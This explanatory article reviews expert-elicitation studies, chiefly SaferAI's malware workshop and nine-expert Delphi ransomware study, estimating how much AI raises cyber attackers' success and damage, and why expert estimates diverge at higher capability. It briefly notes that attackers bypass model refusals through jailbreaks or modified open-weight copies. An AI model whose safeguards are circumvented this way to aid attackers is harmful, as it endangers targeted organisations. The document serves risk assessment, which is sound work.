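# Expert estimates of how much AI helps cyber attackers, and why they diverge at higher capability

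## What does it mean to estimate AI's help to a cyber attacker?

Attackers can use AI systems to write phishing emails, look for flaws in software and produce malicious code. There are few direct measurements of the extra damage this causes, so researchers ask panels of cybersecurity experts to estimate it. One such question, paraphrased, is about a criminal group that, without AI, has a 25% chance of producing working malware for an attack on a large company. Experts estimate the group's chance of success if it has an AI system that can solve a particular hacking puzzle but none harder.

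In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) put this question to a small workshop for each of five puzzles of rising difficulty. They did so on behalf of SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Seven experts finished the exercise, but the analysis left out two who had misread the question. The 25% came from professional forecasters in a separate study, and the workshop experts took it as given.

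The question covers only making malware, which is one step in a longer scenario. In the full scenario, the group breaks into the company through targeted phishing, spreads through its network and steals data or money. The organisers told the experts to assume that the phishing had already worked. So 25% is the chance of completing the malware step, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is lower.

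### Uplift, baseline and capability level

Suppose an expert estimates that an attacker has a 25% chance of success without an AI system and a 40% chance with it. The gap is the expert's estimate of *uplift*, the change that access to the AI system causes in an attacker's success, volume of attacks or damage. Uplift can be stated as a difference (15 percentage points) or a ratio (1.6 times). The choice matters because a probability can't exceed 100%, so an attacker who starts at 25% can gain at most a factor of four, while one who starts at 1% can gain up to a factor of a hundred.

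Estimating AI's help also requires specifying what the attacker could use without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful uplift as the advantage a model gives over search engines, open documents and ordinary software. By that definition, a chatbot provides no uplift by repeating exploit code that anyone could have found with a search.

The *baseline* is the estimated risk when attackers have no useful AI help. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger SaferAI study with a panel of nine experts, takes this to mean that any AI attackers have would fail even the easiest test task in the study. Most of the study's baseline statistics cover a period before attackers used AI widely, as they do now. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI developers increasingly find attackers,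 some of them linked to states, using their models. A doubling "over baseline" therefore does not mean that cybercrime will double from today, since some of the increase may already have happened.

The *capability level* is what the experts assume the AI system can do. Researchers usually state it as the hardest test task the system can solve. At *saturation*, the system reliably solves every task in the chosen test. An expert who learns that a system can solve a puzzle that took the fastest human team two hours still has to guess what else it can do. An analysis by the Golden Gate Institute, last updated in 2025, instead sorts systems into broad classes: chat models of the GPT-4 generation, "agentic" systems that can carry out long series of actions in messy settings, and systems at human level. These classes are closer to describing the abilities an attacker needs, but two readers could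 easily put the same system in different classes, whereas anyone can check whether it solves a given puzzle.

### From one step to annual damage

A chance of success does not by itself say how much harm to expect. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from a formula common in risk management, which multiplies how often someone sets off a chain of events, the probability that the chain runs to its end, and the harm if it does. For cyber attacks they split the first term in two. That leaves four *risk factors*:

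Expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per attack

Probability of success is a *probability factor*, so it can't exceed 100%, while the other three are *quantity factors* and have no upper limit. An attack has several steps (getting in, running code, moving through the network, extracting data), and in the SaferAI models every step must succeed, so the probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. If AI doubles the probability of success at one step and leaves the others unchanged, it doubles the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

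The larger SaferAI study's baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms has about 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year with roughly a 10% chance of technical success. That makes 200 successful attacks a year. If each does $1 million in damage, a round figure chosen for illustration, the expected annual damage is $200 million. If AI raises every factor by half, 15 groups make 300 attempts each and succeed 15% of the time, which gives 675 successful attacks. At $1.5 million each, the total is just over $1 billion, about five times the baseline. Disagreements multiply in the same way, so two experts who differ moderately on each factor, in the same direction, differ greatly on the total.

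Much of the uncertainty is present before AI enters the model. Murray and colleagues put the number of groups at 10, with a range of 1 to 40, and give a range of 75 to 500 for each group's yearly attempts. Multiplying the low ends gives 75 attempts a year worldwide, and multiplying the high ends gives 20,000. Both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so the plausible range is narrower than this.

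The same study separates uplift into kinds that affect defenders differently. *Efficacy uplift* is the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. *Volume uplift* is the number of attacks with AI (attackers times attempts) divided by the baseline number. In the ransomware example, efficacy uplift is 1.5 and volume uplift is 2.25, and multiplying both by the 1.5-fold rise in damage per attack gives the fivefold total. A firm facing only volume uplift has more attacks to repel but still repels the same share of them, whereas under efficacy uplift a larger share gets through.

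*Target uplift* occurs when AI brings larger, richer or better-defended victims within an attacker's reach. It has no formula, so the researchers compare pairs of scenarios in which the same kind of attacker targets either a small firm or a large one, and check whether attackers shift towards the large firm. This method does not work for attacks that do not yet happen. If amateurs began to sabotage the control systems of uranium plants, for example, the baseline would be zero attackers and zero attempts. An increase from zero cannot be expressed as a ratio, so an expert would have to estimate an absolute number with no existing figure to scale from.

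### Attacker tiers

How much a system helps also depends on who is using it. In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, set out five tiers of offensive cyber operation, each with a rough ceiling of people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the tiers in full.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget | Typical operations |
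|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
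| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The tiers describe operations, and one actor can run operations in several tiers. A leading state can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year and reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. SaferAI also applies the scale to actors, where an "OC3 actor" is one whose best operations reach OC3.

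A system helps an attacker only where it supplies something the attacker lacks. In the malware workshop, one expert said that a group with a 25% chance of success probably already had the skills needed for the easiest puzzle, which the fastest human team solved in seven minutes. The same system might help a hobbyist with a few days to spare a lot. It would teach an OC5 team nothing but might save them some hours.

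A small relative gain can still matter a lot when the attacker is already highly capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) makes this point about biological weapons, where state programmes may gain less in proportion because they start from a high level, but more in absolute terms because they have the staff and equipment to exploit a modest improvement. The same reasoning applies to cyber attacks, though the paper's evidence is specific to biological weapons. Suppose AI raises an amateur's chance of success from 1% to 5% in an attack that would cause $10,000 of damage, and a state's from 80% to 90% in one that would cause $1 billion. The amateur's uplift is fivefold and adds $400 of expected damage per attempt, while the state's is about 1.1-fold and adds $100 million.

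SaferAI modelled nine scenarios across all five tiers, but its nine human experts worked on only one, OC3 ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Their answers are therefore evidence about disagreement at that tier only.

### Why ask experts at all?

Counting attacks instead of asking experts would give an incomplete picture. Attackers publish almost nothing about their failures, which are needed to calculate a success rate. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation, and they can only report what they have noticed.

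For their ransomware baseline, Murray and colleagues used court cases and data on operations such as LockBit to estimate that each criminal carried out three or four successful attacks a year. They divided this by an assumed success rate of 10% to get about 35 attempts per person, or 350 for a group of ten. (They settled on 200 after giving more weight to an estimate of how many attacks such a group has the staff to run.) With an assumed success rate of 40%, the same record of victims would have implied fewer than 90 attempts per group. It would also have left less room for AI to help, because a 40% success rate can rise at most two and a half times, while a 10% rate can rise tenfold.

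Even a clear rise in attacks would not show how much AI had contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely let anyone separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Controlled trials would be better evidence than expert estimates. Researchers could give some participants an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare the results. Such trials are expensive, and *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found few of them. They are practically impossible for the top tier of attackers, since no one can recruit a hostile intelligence service's elite units and have them attack real espionage targets. Trials can also only test systems that exist, so anyone deciding what safeguards the next system will need has to rely on judgement, more or less well organised, about capabilities that no one has yet observed.

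*Expert elicitation* uses formal methods to draw out and combine specialists' judgements, usually over several rounds. The standard precedent is nuclear safety. Murray and colleagues note in their account of the malware workshop that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert elicitation to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. This shows that a regulator can work with such estimates, but not that cybersecurity experts are good at producing them. Their skill is hard to check because no data yet link a test score to a change in a risk factor.

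Suitable people are also hard to find, since they need to know both AI and cybersecurity. SaferAI approached 43 experts to recruit the nine in its larger study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, rates human specialists as the most valid source of estimates but a scarce one. It is still an open question whether superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) could stand in for them.

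### Disagreement and uncertainty

Suppose two experts answer the malware question for a fairly strong system. One says 30% and would be surprised by anything outside 27% to 33%. The other says 60% and would be surprised by anything outside 56% to 64%. Their *disagreement*, the spread between experts' best guesses, is large, but their *uncertainty*, the width of the range each expert gives around their own guess, is small.

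Suppose instead that both say 45%, and each considers anything from 15% to 80% plausible. They no longer disagree, but both are very uncertain.

Both pairs average 45%, so a report that gave only the average would hide the difference between them. The ranges of the first pair do not overlap, so at least one of those experts is badly wrong, and the useful next step is to find out which assumption divides them. The second pair already agree, so only better evidence can improve their estimates. They could still both be wrong, because two experts who read the same articles can make the same mistake.

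The malware workshop recorded only a best guess from each expert, so its results show how much the experts disagreed but little about how uncertain each one was. In the larger study, each expert also gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between them, so we can distinguish disagreement between experts from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Attackers with unrestricted access

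Both SaferAI studies assume that the attacker can use all of the AI system's capabilities. AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor for misuse, but an attacker may get round the refusals with a carefully worded prompt (a *jailbreak*) or by running a modified copy of a model whose files are public. The workshop's organisers split the malware probability into the chance of getting access and the chance of success given access, and asked only about the second. In the larger study, Murray and colleagues left out the chance of getting access because, they argued, even leading models could still be jailbroken, so determined attackers could use most capabilities.

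Leaving out access can change the estimate a good deal. If a system would raise a group's chance of success from 25% to 50%, but only one group in five gets unrestricted use of it, the average chance across all groups is 30%, an uplift of 5 points rather than 25. An access term should scale only the added risk, because attackers who can't get into the system still do the damage they would have done without it.

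The assumption that attackers have unrestricted access to a model is more realistic for some systems and attackers than for others. Once a developer publishes a model's files, as the Golden Gate Institute observes, anyone can use the model for any purpose and remove its filters, so the assumption is accurate. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the assumption is closer to a worst case. An amateur may depend on a jailbreak that someone else has posted online, while a state might steal the model.

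Having access to AI is also different from using it. The larger study assumes that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI, and it leaves out any new defences that companies might adopt in response, some of which could use AI. The study's justification is that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders.

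## How far apart were the experts at each level of capability?

SaferAI has asked two panels of human experts how much AI helps attackers. The malware workshop, which it reported in March 2025, covered one step of an attack, and five people gave complete, usable answers. The larger study, from December 2025, used the *Delphi* method, in which experts estimate alone, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. It had nine experts and covered ten risk factors in one ransomware scenario.

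In the workshop, the experts nearly agreed about the weakest AI system but were up to 37 percentage points apart on the strongest. In the larger study, disagreement widened for quantity factors but not for probability factors. The workshop result doesn't fit that pattern, because its question was about a probability.

### The malware workshop

The workshop's puzzles came from Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking contests. In each task, the solver has to get past some protection or make sense of some code to find a hidden piece of text. Cybench lists each task's *first solve time*, which is how long the fastest human team took, and Murray and colleagues used it to measure difficulty.

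The organisers chose five Cybench tasks that involve attack more than defence and have some relevance to malware. In the easiest, *It Has Begun*, the solver reads a malicious script and finds data hidden in it. In *Network Tools*, the solver takes control of a program by feeding it more data than it has room for. In *Unbreakable* and *Just Another Pickle Jail*, the solver escapes restrictions on Python code. In the hardest, *Frog WAF*, the solver gets commands past a firewall that filters what users type into a website. Only four Cybench tasks took the fastest team longer than *Frog WAF*, and the organisers left them out because they had less to do with malware.

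The two-hour workshop took place online. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter an estimate with a short reason, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. They worked in two groups, A and B, which held separate discussions. The organisers separated experts from the same organisation and included people from both the public and private sectors in each group.

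Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine attended. Two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of those seven, who had misread what they were asked. The paper's table of raw answers lists answers from seven experts for the first two puzzles and five for the other three. Those counts fit if the table omits the two excluded experts and the blanks belong to the two who left early.

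The table below gives each expert's final estimate, in per cent, of the criminals' chance of producing working malware. The letter before each expert's number shows their discussion group. Without AI, the chance is 25%.

| Puzzle | First solve time | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B5 | B6 | B7 | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28 | 29 | 28 | 28 | 25.5 | 30 | 25.5 | 4.5 |
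| Network Tools | 42 min | 45 | 41 | 35 | 45 | 27 | 28 | 28 | 18 |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40 | – | 32 | 45 | 30 | – | 30 | 15 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60 | – | 55 | 60 | 33 | – | 33 | 27 |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70 | – | 70 | 75 | 38 | – | 38 | 37 |

The range of estimates also widened among the five experts who answered throughout, so the loss of two experts halfway through does not explain the widening. Among those five, the range was 2.5 points on the first puzzle and 18, 15, 27 and 37 points on the others.

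The range does not grow at every step, though. *Unbreakable* took the fastest team about three times as long as *Network Tools*, yet the five experts' average estimate fell from 36% to 35% and their range narrowed. Expert A1 thought *Unbreakable* was more tedious than creative, and therefore a weaker sign of usefulness to a malware author. A4 suspected that its solve time was a misleading guide to difficulty. First solve time is therefore a rough measure of capability, and how much the experts disagree at a given level depends partly on which puzzle the organisers picked to represent it.

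### What the headline figures leave out

In their summary of the workshop, Murray and colleagues put the criminals' chance of success at 30–35% with AI models of that time and at 40–65% with a model that saturates Cybench.

The first range fits the answers well. In a joint test by the American and British government AI institutes in late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and four other models reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with first solve times of up to 32 minutes, but only a few harder ones. That puts the models between the first and second puzzles, for which the experts' final estimates average 28% and 36%.

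The second range is harder to interpret because it contains none of the five final estimates for the hardest puzzle. Two experts said 38% and the other three said 70% or more. The average of all five was 58%, which nobody in the workshop had proposed.

The paper's curve follows the average answer as the puzzles get harder. The researchers drew it with a Bayesian method that gives less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more, so the hardest puzzle has relatively little influence on the curve's shape. This is a sensible precaution with so little data, but a reader who takes 40–65% as the range of expert opinion will think the experts agreed much more than they did.

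### Two groups with two answers

Almost all of the disagreement at the highest level of capability was between the two groups. On *Frog WAF*, the three remaining members of Group A were within 5 points of one another, and the two members of Group B gave identical estimates. The closest estimates from the two groups were 32 points apart.

Murray and colleagues attribute the split to two lines of reasoning that emerged in the discussions. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a system that solves hard technical problems would supply what they lack. Its members also saw the harder puzzles as close to real malware work. Group B replied, in effect, that a contest puzzle is one isolated problem, whereas real malware development involves many connected ones. They added that few criminals know how to build an effective set-up around a language model. (This distance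 between a test and the real task is the *inference gap*, one of the possible reasons for disagreement taken up later.)

The written comments show the same difference. A4 and B5 both thought the fourth puzzle was difficult, but they disagreed about how much its difficulty mattered. A4 reasoned that a system able to escape such a tightly restricted environment would be much better than the attacker A4 had been imagining. B5 admitted that they could not solve the puzzle in four hours, but raised their estimate only from 30% to 33%, commenting that "building LLM tools is still hard".

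Comparing the estimates from before and after each discussion shows how the discussions changed the spread. The figures below are in percentage points and cover the five experts who answered throughout.

| | It Has Begun | Network Tools | Unbreakable | Pickle Jail | Frog WAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range before discussion | 10 | 28 | 20 | 28 | 38 |
| Range after discussion | 2.5 | 18 | 15 | 27 | 37 |
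| Gap between group averages, before | 5.4 | 15.5 | 10 | 18.2 | 32.5 |
| Gap between group averages, after | 2.5 | 14.2 | 9 | 25.3 | 33.7 |

Discussion brought the experts closer together on the easier puzzles but hardly at all on the two hardest. On *Pickle Jail* it pushed the groups apart. A3 began at 40%, well below the other two members of Group A, and moved up to 55%, while Group B settled on 33%. Before discussion, the range was 28 points on both the second and fourth puzzles, so some of the widening in the final estimates comes from discussion.

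It is unclear whether the discussions created the split or the groups differed from the start. On the first puzzle, before any discussion, every member of Group A gave a higher estimate than two of the three in Group B. The third, B6, started at 75% and dropped to 30% after discussion. On the second puzzle, every initial estimate in Group A was higher than every initial estimate in Group B. That suggests the groups' members differed to begin with, though by then each group had already had one discussion. On the last puzzle, B5 wrote that the discussion had been a reason to think less about how hard the task was and more about whether it resembled a real network, so at least one expert had adopted the group's framing of the question.

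The five final estimates were not independent, because the members of each group had heard one another's reasons on every puzzle. A different mix of people might have produced one cluster of estimates or three. Murray and colleagues suggest treating Group B's figures as a conservative lower bound on uplift, and they note how closely its members agreed. But for the last three puzzles, Group B consisted of two people who had been exchanging views for most of two hours, so their agreement is weak evidence that the true uplift is no lower than their estimates.

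### How much the workshop can bear

Some participants told the organisers they had felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Both groups' estimates rose, so this bias may have lifted the whole curve. If it affected Group A more than Group B, it also widened the gap between them. Showing some of the experts the puzzles in random order would have tested for this bias.

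Murray and colleagues noticed that experts were also answering on slightly different assumptions. Participants asked how well the target company was defended, how long the criminals had and how well they could use language models. The question didn't specify whether a system that "can solve" a puzzle does so every time or only occasionally, or whether it needs several attempts. Part of the range therefore reflects different readings of the question, which clearer wording could have removed.

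The workshop asked for a single number, which also left out doubts that the experts expressed in writing. On *Frog WAF*, A3 warned that they might have overestimated because their Java skills were weak, and A1 gave the same warning because the puzzle had looked harder than its solve time implied. On *Pickle Jail*, A4 found the task very impressive but admitted to not following every stage. All three were in the group with the higher estimates. If they had given ranges, these might have extended some way down towards Group B's figures, which would make the groups less opposed than the table suggests.

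### The nine-expert Delphi study

The larger study addressed several of these weaknesses. In the accompanying methodology paper, Murray and colleagues count a system as able to solve a task if it gets the task right more than nine times out of ten. Such a system can also solve easier tasks, but it mostly fails or makes mistakes on harder ones. The researchers encouraged experts to infer the system's broader abilities instead of considering only the skills needed for that task. They also gave the experts forecasting advice and simple exercises in judging their own confidence.

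The experts made their first estimates alone, in their own time. They then met in an online workshop, where superforecasters questioned their reasoning, and afterwards made their final estimates alone. The work took up to a month, part-time. Each expert estimated ten risk factors at five capability levels, for a total of 50 best guesses per round, or 450 across the panel. With every best guess, they gave a range and stated their confidence in it.

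The capability levels came from two tests, Cybench for half the factors and BountyBench for the other half. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws that companies had paid people rewards for finding. To limit the work, the researchers left out steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time. The baselines below are for a criminal group of about ten people attacking small and medium-sized firms.

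| Risk factor | Kind | Baseline | Test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access (getting into the network) | Probability | 60% | BountyBench |
| Execution (running malicious code) | Probability | 50% | BountyBench |
| Privilege escalation (gaining administrator rights) | Probability | 70% | BountyBench |
| Lateral movement (spreading through the network) | Probability | 65% | Cybench |
| Impact (encrypting data and blocking recovery) | Probability | 80% | Cybench |
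| Financial theft (getting the victim to pay) | Probability | 30% | Cybench |
| Number of criminal groups | Quantity | 10 | BountyBench |
| Attempts per group per year | Quantity | 200 | BountyBench |
| Ransom per attack, averaged over payers and non-payers | Quantity | $165,000 | Cybench |
| Recovery cost per attack | Quantity | $650,000 | Cybench |

The nine experts were a convenience sample of people who agreed to take part. They may also overlap with the earlier panel, since three people named as participants in the workshop paper's acknowledgements co-wrote the later report. The two studies are therefore not entirely independent, and neither shows what cybersecurity experts in general believe.

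### Where disagreement grew and where it did not

Murray and colleagues report that the experts' estimates varied much more for quantity factors than for probability factors. The variance for quantities also rose as the tasks got harder, while the variance for probabilities stayed about the same. They caution that this contrast could arise simply because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

The executive summary of the same report states the finding more broadly. It says that the variance in uplift estimates increases as the benchmark task gets more difficult, which suggests that disagreement widened for all ten factors. The results section is more specific and should take precedence. It reports widening for the four quantities as a class and no such trend for the other six factors as a class. The report gives no figure for the trend, so its size cannot be compared with the workshop's 37 points.

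Disagreement can be large even if it stays steady across capability levels. In the first round of estimates, according to the report's notes on the online workshop, the spread was large for lateral movement, and financial theft was among the probability factors with the most disagreement. Many experts found it hard to say what a system's skill at hacking puzzles implied about its ability to get a victim to pay. This uncertainty applies to easy puzzles as much as to hard ones, so it could cause disagreement at every capability level without producing a trend.

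The pattern also differed between probability factors. In the notes, estimates for privilege escalation trend slightly upward and range quite widely on the later tasks. Disagreement therefore looks like it widened for this factor, although the results show no widening for probability factors overall. The second round may have narrowed the range, or disagreement may have narrowed on other factors. Estimates for initial access started flat, jumped in the middle and then levelled off. If experts place such a jump at different tasks, they will disagree most around the middle of the scale and may converge again at the top.

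In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) compared both panels with panels of language models playing experts. They, too, found that open-ended counts were among the quantities every panel was least certain about. Their work is only a partial check on SaferAI's, since it uses the same human answers and Fritz co-wrote the larger study. They traced one gap between the human and simulated answers in the ransomware study to an ambiguous instruction about what the experts should take as given. Even in the more careful study, then, some estimates may be answers to a slightly different question from the one intended.

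### Why the two studies differ on probabilities

Experts' estimates of the one probability in the malware workshop covered a range about eight times wider at higher AI capability, but estimates of the six probabilities in the Delphi study did not generally spread further apart. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

One possible explanation is that the workshop's estimates had more room to rise. They started from 25%, which left the experts 75 points in which to disagree, whereas five of the six probabilities in the Delphi study started at 50% or more. The exception, financial theft, started at 30% and did produce a lot of disagreement, though the notes do not describe that disagreement as growing with capability.

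Another is that the nine experts discussed their estimates with each other. In the workshop, the two groups never had to answer each other's arguments. Group B objected that contest puzzles are unlike real attacks, and Group A argued that many criminal groups lack the technical skill such a system would supply. The Delphi experts also had a stricter definition of "can solve", far more time, and a second round that they completed alone.

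The kind of task may also matter. The workshop asked about making malware, where coding skill is central, so how much experts expect from a better coder depends directly on how seriously they take coding puzzles. The Delphi study included steps such as lateral movement, which depend heavily on how the victim has set up its network. That dependence might limit how far apart optimistic and sceptical experts can get.

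We can't tell from the two studies which of these explanations is right. Anyone can recalculate the workshop's result from the table, but at the top levels it rests on five people in two clusters. The Delphi result rests on more people, more questions and a better procedure, so its finding of no general trend deserves more weight for probabilities.

With nine experts, a few unusual answers can affect the variance a lot. In one case, an expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, which would mean that AI made attackers considerably worse off. Murray and colleagues think the expert may have ignored the baseline. In another, an expert gave the same estimate at all five capability levels for one factor. An answer like that adds to the widening because the other experts' estimates move away from it as the tasks get harder.

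### Did the outliers know they were outliers?

The Delphi study also recorded how confident the experts were. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less confident, since eight other informed people reached a different conclusion from the same material. Murray and colleagues checked whether such experts were in fact less confident.

For each estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range (highest plausible value minus lowest) and the distance between the expert's best guess and the panel's average. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two for each expert. This statistic compares rankings, so it is 1 if an expert's ranges always get wider as their estimates get further from the average, and close to 0 if there is no relation.

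The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The expert with the highest score gave noticeably wider ranges when their estimates were far from the other experts'. The lowest-scoring expert's stated uncertainty was almost unrelated to how unusual their estimates were.

Murray and colleagues conclude that some experts adjust their ranges appropriately, while others may be systematically over- or underconfident. A rank correlation can't fully support the second conclusion. An expert whose ranges are all ten times too narrow could still score 0.8 if the narrowest ones are in the right places. A low score shows that an expert's uncertainty does not follow disagreement, but not whether the ranges are too wide or too narrow. The measure also uses the panel's average as its reference point. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole panel could be far from the truth, so an outlier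 with a narrow range might be the only expert who is right, and not overconfident.

One expert's range does not mean the same as another's, which makes these estimates harder to use. If two experts both give a range of 100 to 400 attempts a year, one may have widened it after noticing that others disagreed, while the other may give a range that wide whether or not others disagree.

### The tails of total risk

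The researchers also combined the ten factors into a total annual damage figure. They fitted a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly drew values from these distributions and multiplied them to get a range of possible totals. Each draw used the answers of one expert picked at random, so the result is a mixture of nine experts' views.

They did this at three levels: the baseline, the state of the art in October 2025, and saturation of both tests. To compare the shapes, they centred each distribution on its median and divided by the width of its middle half. As capability rose, the human panel's distribution became steadily more *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme totals lay further out relative to the middle. With AI, a small number of very large draws pulled the mean up so far that more than three quarters of the draws fell below it.

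Murray and colleagues explain this by noting that nobody has yet observed a system at the saturated level, which makes estimates of its effects more uncertain. The experts' discussion supports that explanation. However, the heavy tails do not show that the experts disagreed more as capability rose. The mixture would have a similar tail if all nine experts thought a disaster was possible but unlikely, or if eight expected moderate damage and the ninth expected a disaster.

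The human estimate for the middle level, "state of the art" AI, also describes a system less capable than the ones that already existed. The researchers estimated that the best system of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could handle Cybench tasks with first solve times of up to about 45 minutes. The human experts had answered questions about only five tasks, and the hardest of those it could handle had a first solve time of 11 minutes.

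The panel's combined estimates of total risk rose with each harder task on both tests. Some of that consistency may come from the format, because the experts saw all the task descriptions at once and would naturally have put their answers in ascending order.

### The steeper rise on BountyBench

Estimates of uplift rose more steeply from the easiest task to the hardest for the factors tied to BountyBench than for those tied to Cybench. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. BountyBench may be more relevant to its factors because it uses flaws in real software, or its five tasks may cover a wider range of difficulty.

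The choice of tasks gives some support to the second explanation. In the researchers' ranking, the chosen BountyBench tasks range from the 3rd easiest of 47 to the hardest, while the chosen Cybench tasks range from the 3rd easiest to the 38th easiest of 42. AI systems had also made less progress on BountyBench. The best result the researchers used was about 12.5%, compared with 55% on most of Cybench, so the top of BountyBench's scale was further from anything the experts had seen.

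A third possibility is that the risk factors explain the difference. No factor was paired with both tests, so comparing the tests also means comparing different parts of an attack. The researchers paired BountyBench with getting into the network, running code and launching more attacks, where finding software flaws is directly useful, but they paired Cybench with several factors that have little to do with either test. They say that neither test is ideal for lateral movement or ransom negotiations, and that the size of a ransom probably depends little on performance in either. Experts who agreed would have given about the same estimate for each of those factors however hard the puzzles were. Asking the same experts about one factor using both sets of tasks would separate the effect of the test from the effect of the factor.

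## Does the widening depend on how estimates are measured and combined?

The widening depends partly on how estimates are measured and combined. In the malware workshop, the experts' estimates spread further apart in percentage points for the stronger systems, but the experts also expected much more help from those systems, and their disagreement did not grow relative to the help they expected. In the larger study, the 100% ceiling on probabilities could hide real widening, and some of the widening for quantities could come from the numbers getting bigger.

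### Four ways to measure the same gap

The simplest measure of disagreement is the range, which is the highest estimate minus the lowest, in percentage points. Another is the ratio, which is the highest estimate divided by the lowest. On a log scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so going from 10 attackers to 20 is as big a step as going from 100 to 200. For probabilities, analysts often use the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure (a 75% chance is odds of 3). They can also subtract the 25% baseline and compare only the percentage points that each expert thinks AI adds.

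The table shows all four measures for the final estimates of the five people who answered every question in Murray and colleagues' workshop.

| | It Has Begun | Network Tools | Unbreakable | Pickle Jail | Frog WAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range in percentage points | 2.5 | 18 | 15 | 27 | 37 |
| Highest probability ÷ lowest | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Highest odds ÷ lowest | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
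| Most points added ÷ fewest | 6 | 10 | 4 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

From the second puzzle to the fifth, the range in points doubled. The ratio of probabilities rose only from 1.7 to 2.0, which is about a third wider on a log scale. The ratio of added points fell from 10 to less than 4. (On the first puzzle that ratio means little, because the experts thought AI added between 0.5 and 3 points, and rounding could change it a lot.)

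On every puzzle, Group B expected an average gain between 15% and 36% of the gain Group A expected, with no steady trend. That is roughly what would happen if Group B had discounted puzzle results by a fixed proportion from the start. A heavy discount makes a difference of only 2 or 3 points when Group A expects AI to add 3 points, but a similar discount makes a difference of more than 30 when Group A expects 47, which is why the range grew.

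Which measure to use depends on the question. The ratio matters to an insurer forecasting losses, because 75% means about twice as many successful attacks as 38%. Added percentage points are the better measure of whether experts' views of AI move apart as it improves. By that measure, the workshop estimates show no sign of divergence, though five people in two groups are weak evidence either way.

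### Where a ceiling can hide disagreement

Because a probability can't exceed 100%, AI could at most quadruple the workshop's malware probability. It could at most double the probabilities of five of the six attack steps in the larger study, which started at 50% or higher. One of these steps, encrypting data and blocking recovery, started at 80%, so two experts who both think AI helps attackers can't differ by more than 20 points on it. The number of criminal groups has no such limit, so one expert could say 12 and another 200.

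In their notes on the discussion, Murray and colleagues record that some experts put that step at nearly 100% for the harder tasks. Near 100%, a small gap in percentage points can hide a large disagreement. An expert who says 95% is only 4 points below one who says 99%, but expects five times as many attacks to fail. That difference matters to a defender who is counting failed attacks, but it makes almost no difference to the expected damage.

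The ceiling could therefore explain why disagreement about probabilities stayed flat, but not why disagreement about quantities grew. The units might explain that growth. Suppose that, with a weak AI system, one expert expects 220 attempts per group per year and another expects 330. With a strong system, both triple their estimates, to 660 and 990. The gap grows from 110 to 330 and the variance becomes nine times larger, yet the second expert's estimate is still 1.5 times the first's. Dividing every estimate by the baseline of 200 doesn't remove this effect, because the gap between the resulting multiples also triples.

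Murray and colleagues describe this trend in terms of variance but do not state the scale. If they used raw numbers or multiples of the baseline, some of the widening is probably an arithmetic effect of larger estimates. When they compare human experts with simulated ones, they use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. This coefficient would stay the same in the example above. If it rose for the quantity factors, that would be better evidence that the experts' disagreement grew.

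### How small differences multiply

Moderate disagreements about several factors can multiply into a large disagreement about total risk. Suppose one expert thinks AI will triple the number of attackers, triple each attacker's attempts, raise the probability of success by 50% and double the damage per attack, while another thinks it will raise each of the four by 20%. Multiplying the four factors gives a 27-fold increase in total risk for the first expert and about a 2-fold increase for the second. Their totals differ by a factor of about 13, although their estimates of any single factor differ by at most 2.5 times.

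Taking logs turns this multiplication into addition, so the gap can be split among the factors. The number of attackers and the attempts per attacker each account for 36% of it, the damage for 20% and the probability of success for 9%. Murray and colleagues use the same property to work out how much of the estimated uplift is due to each factor.

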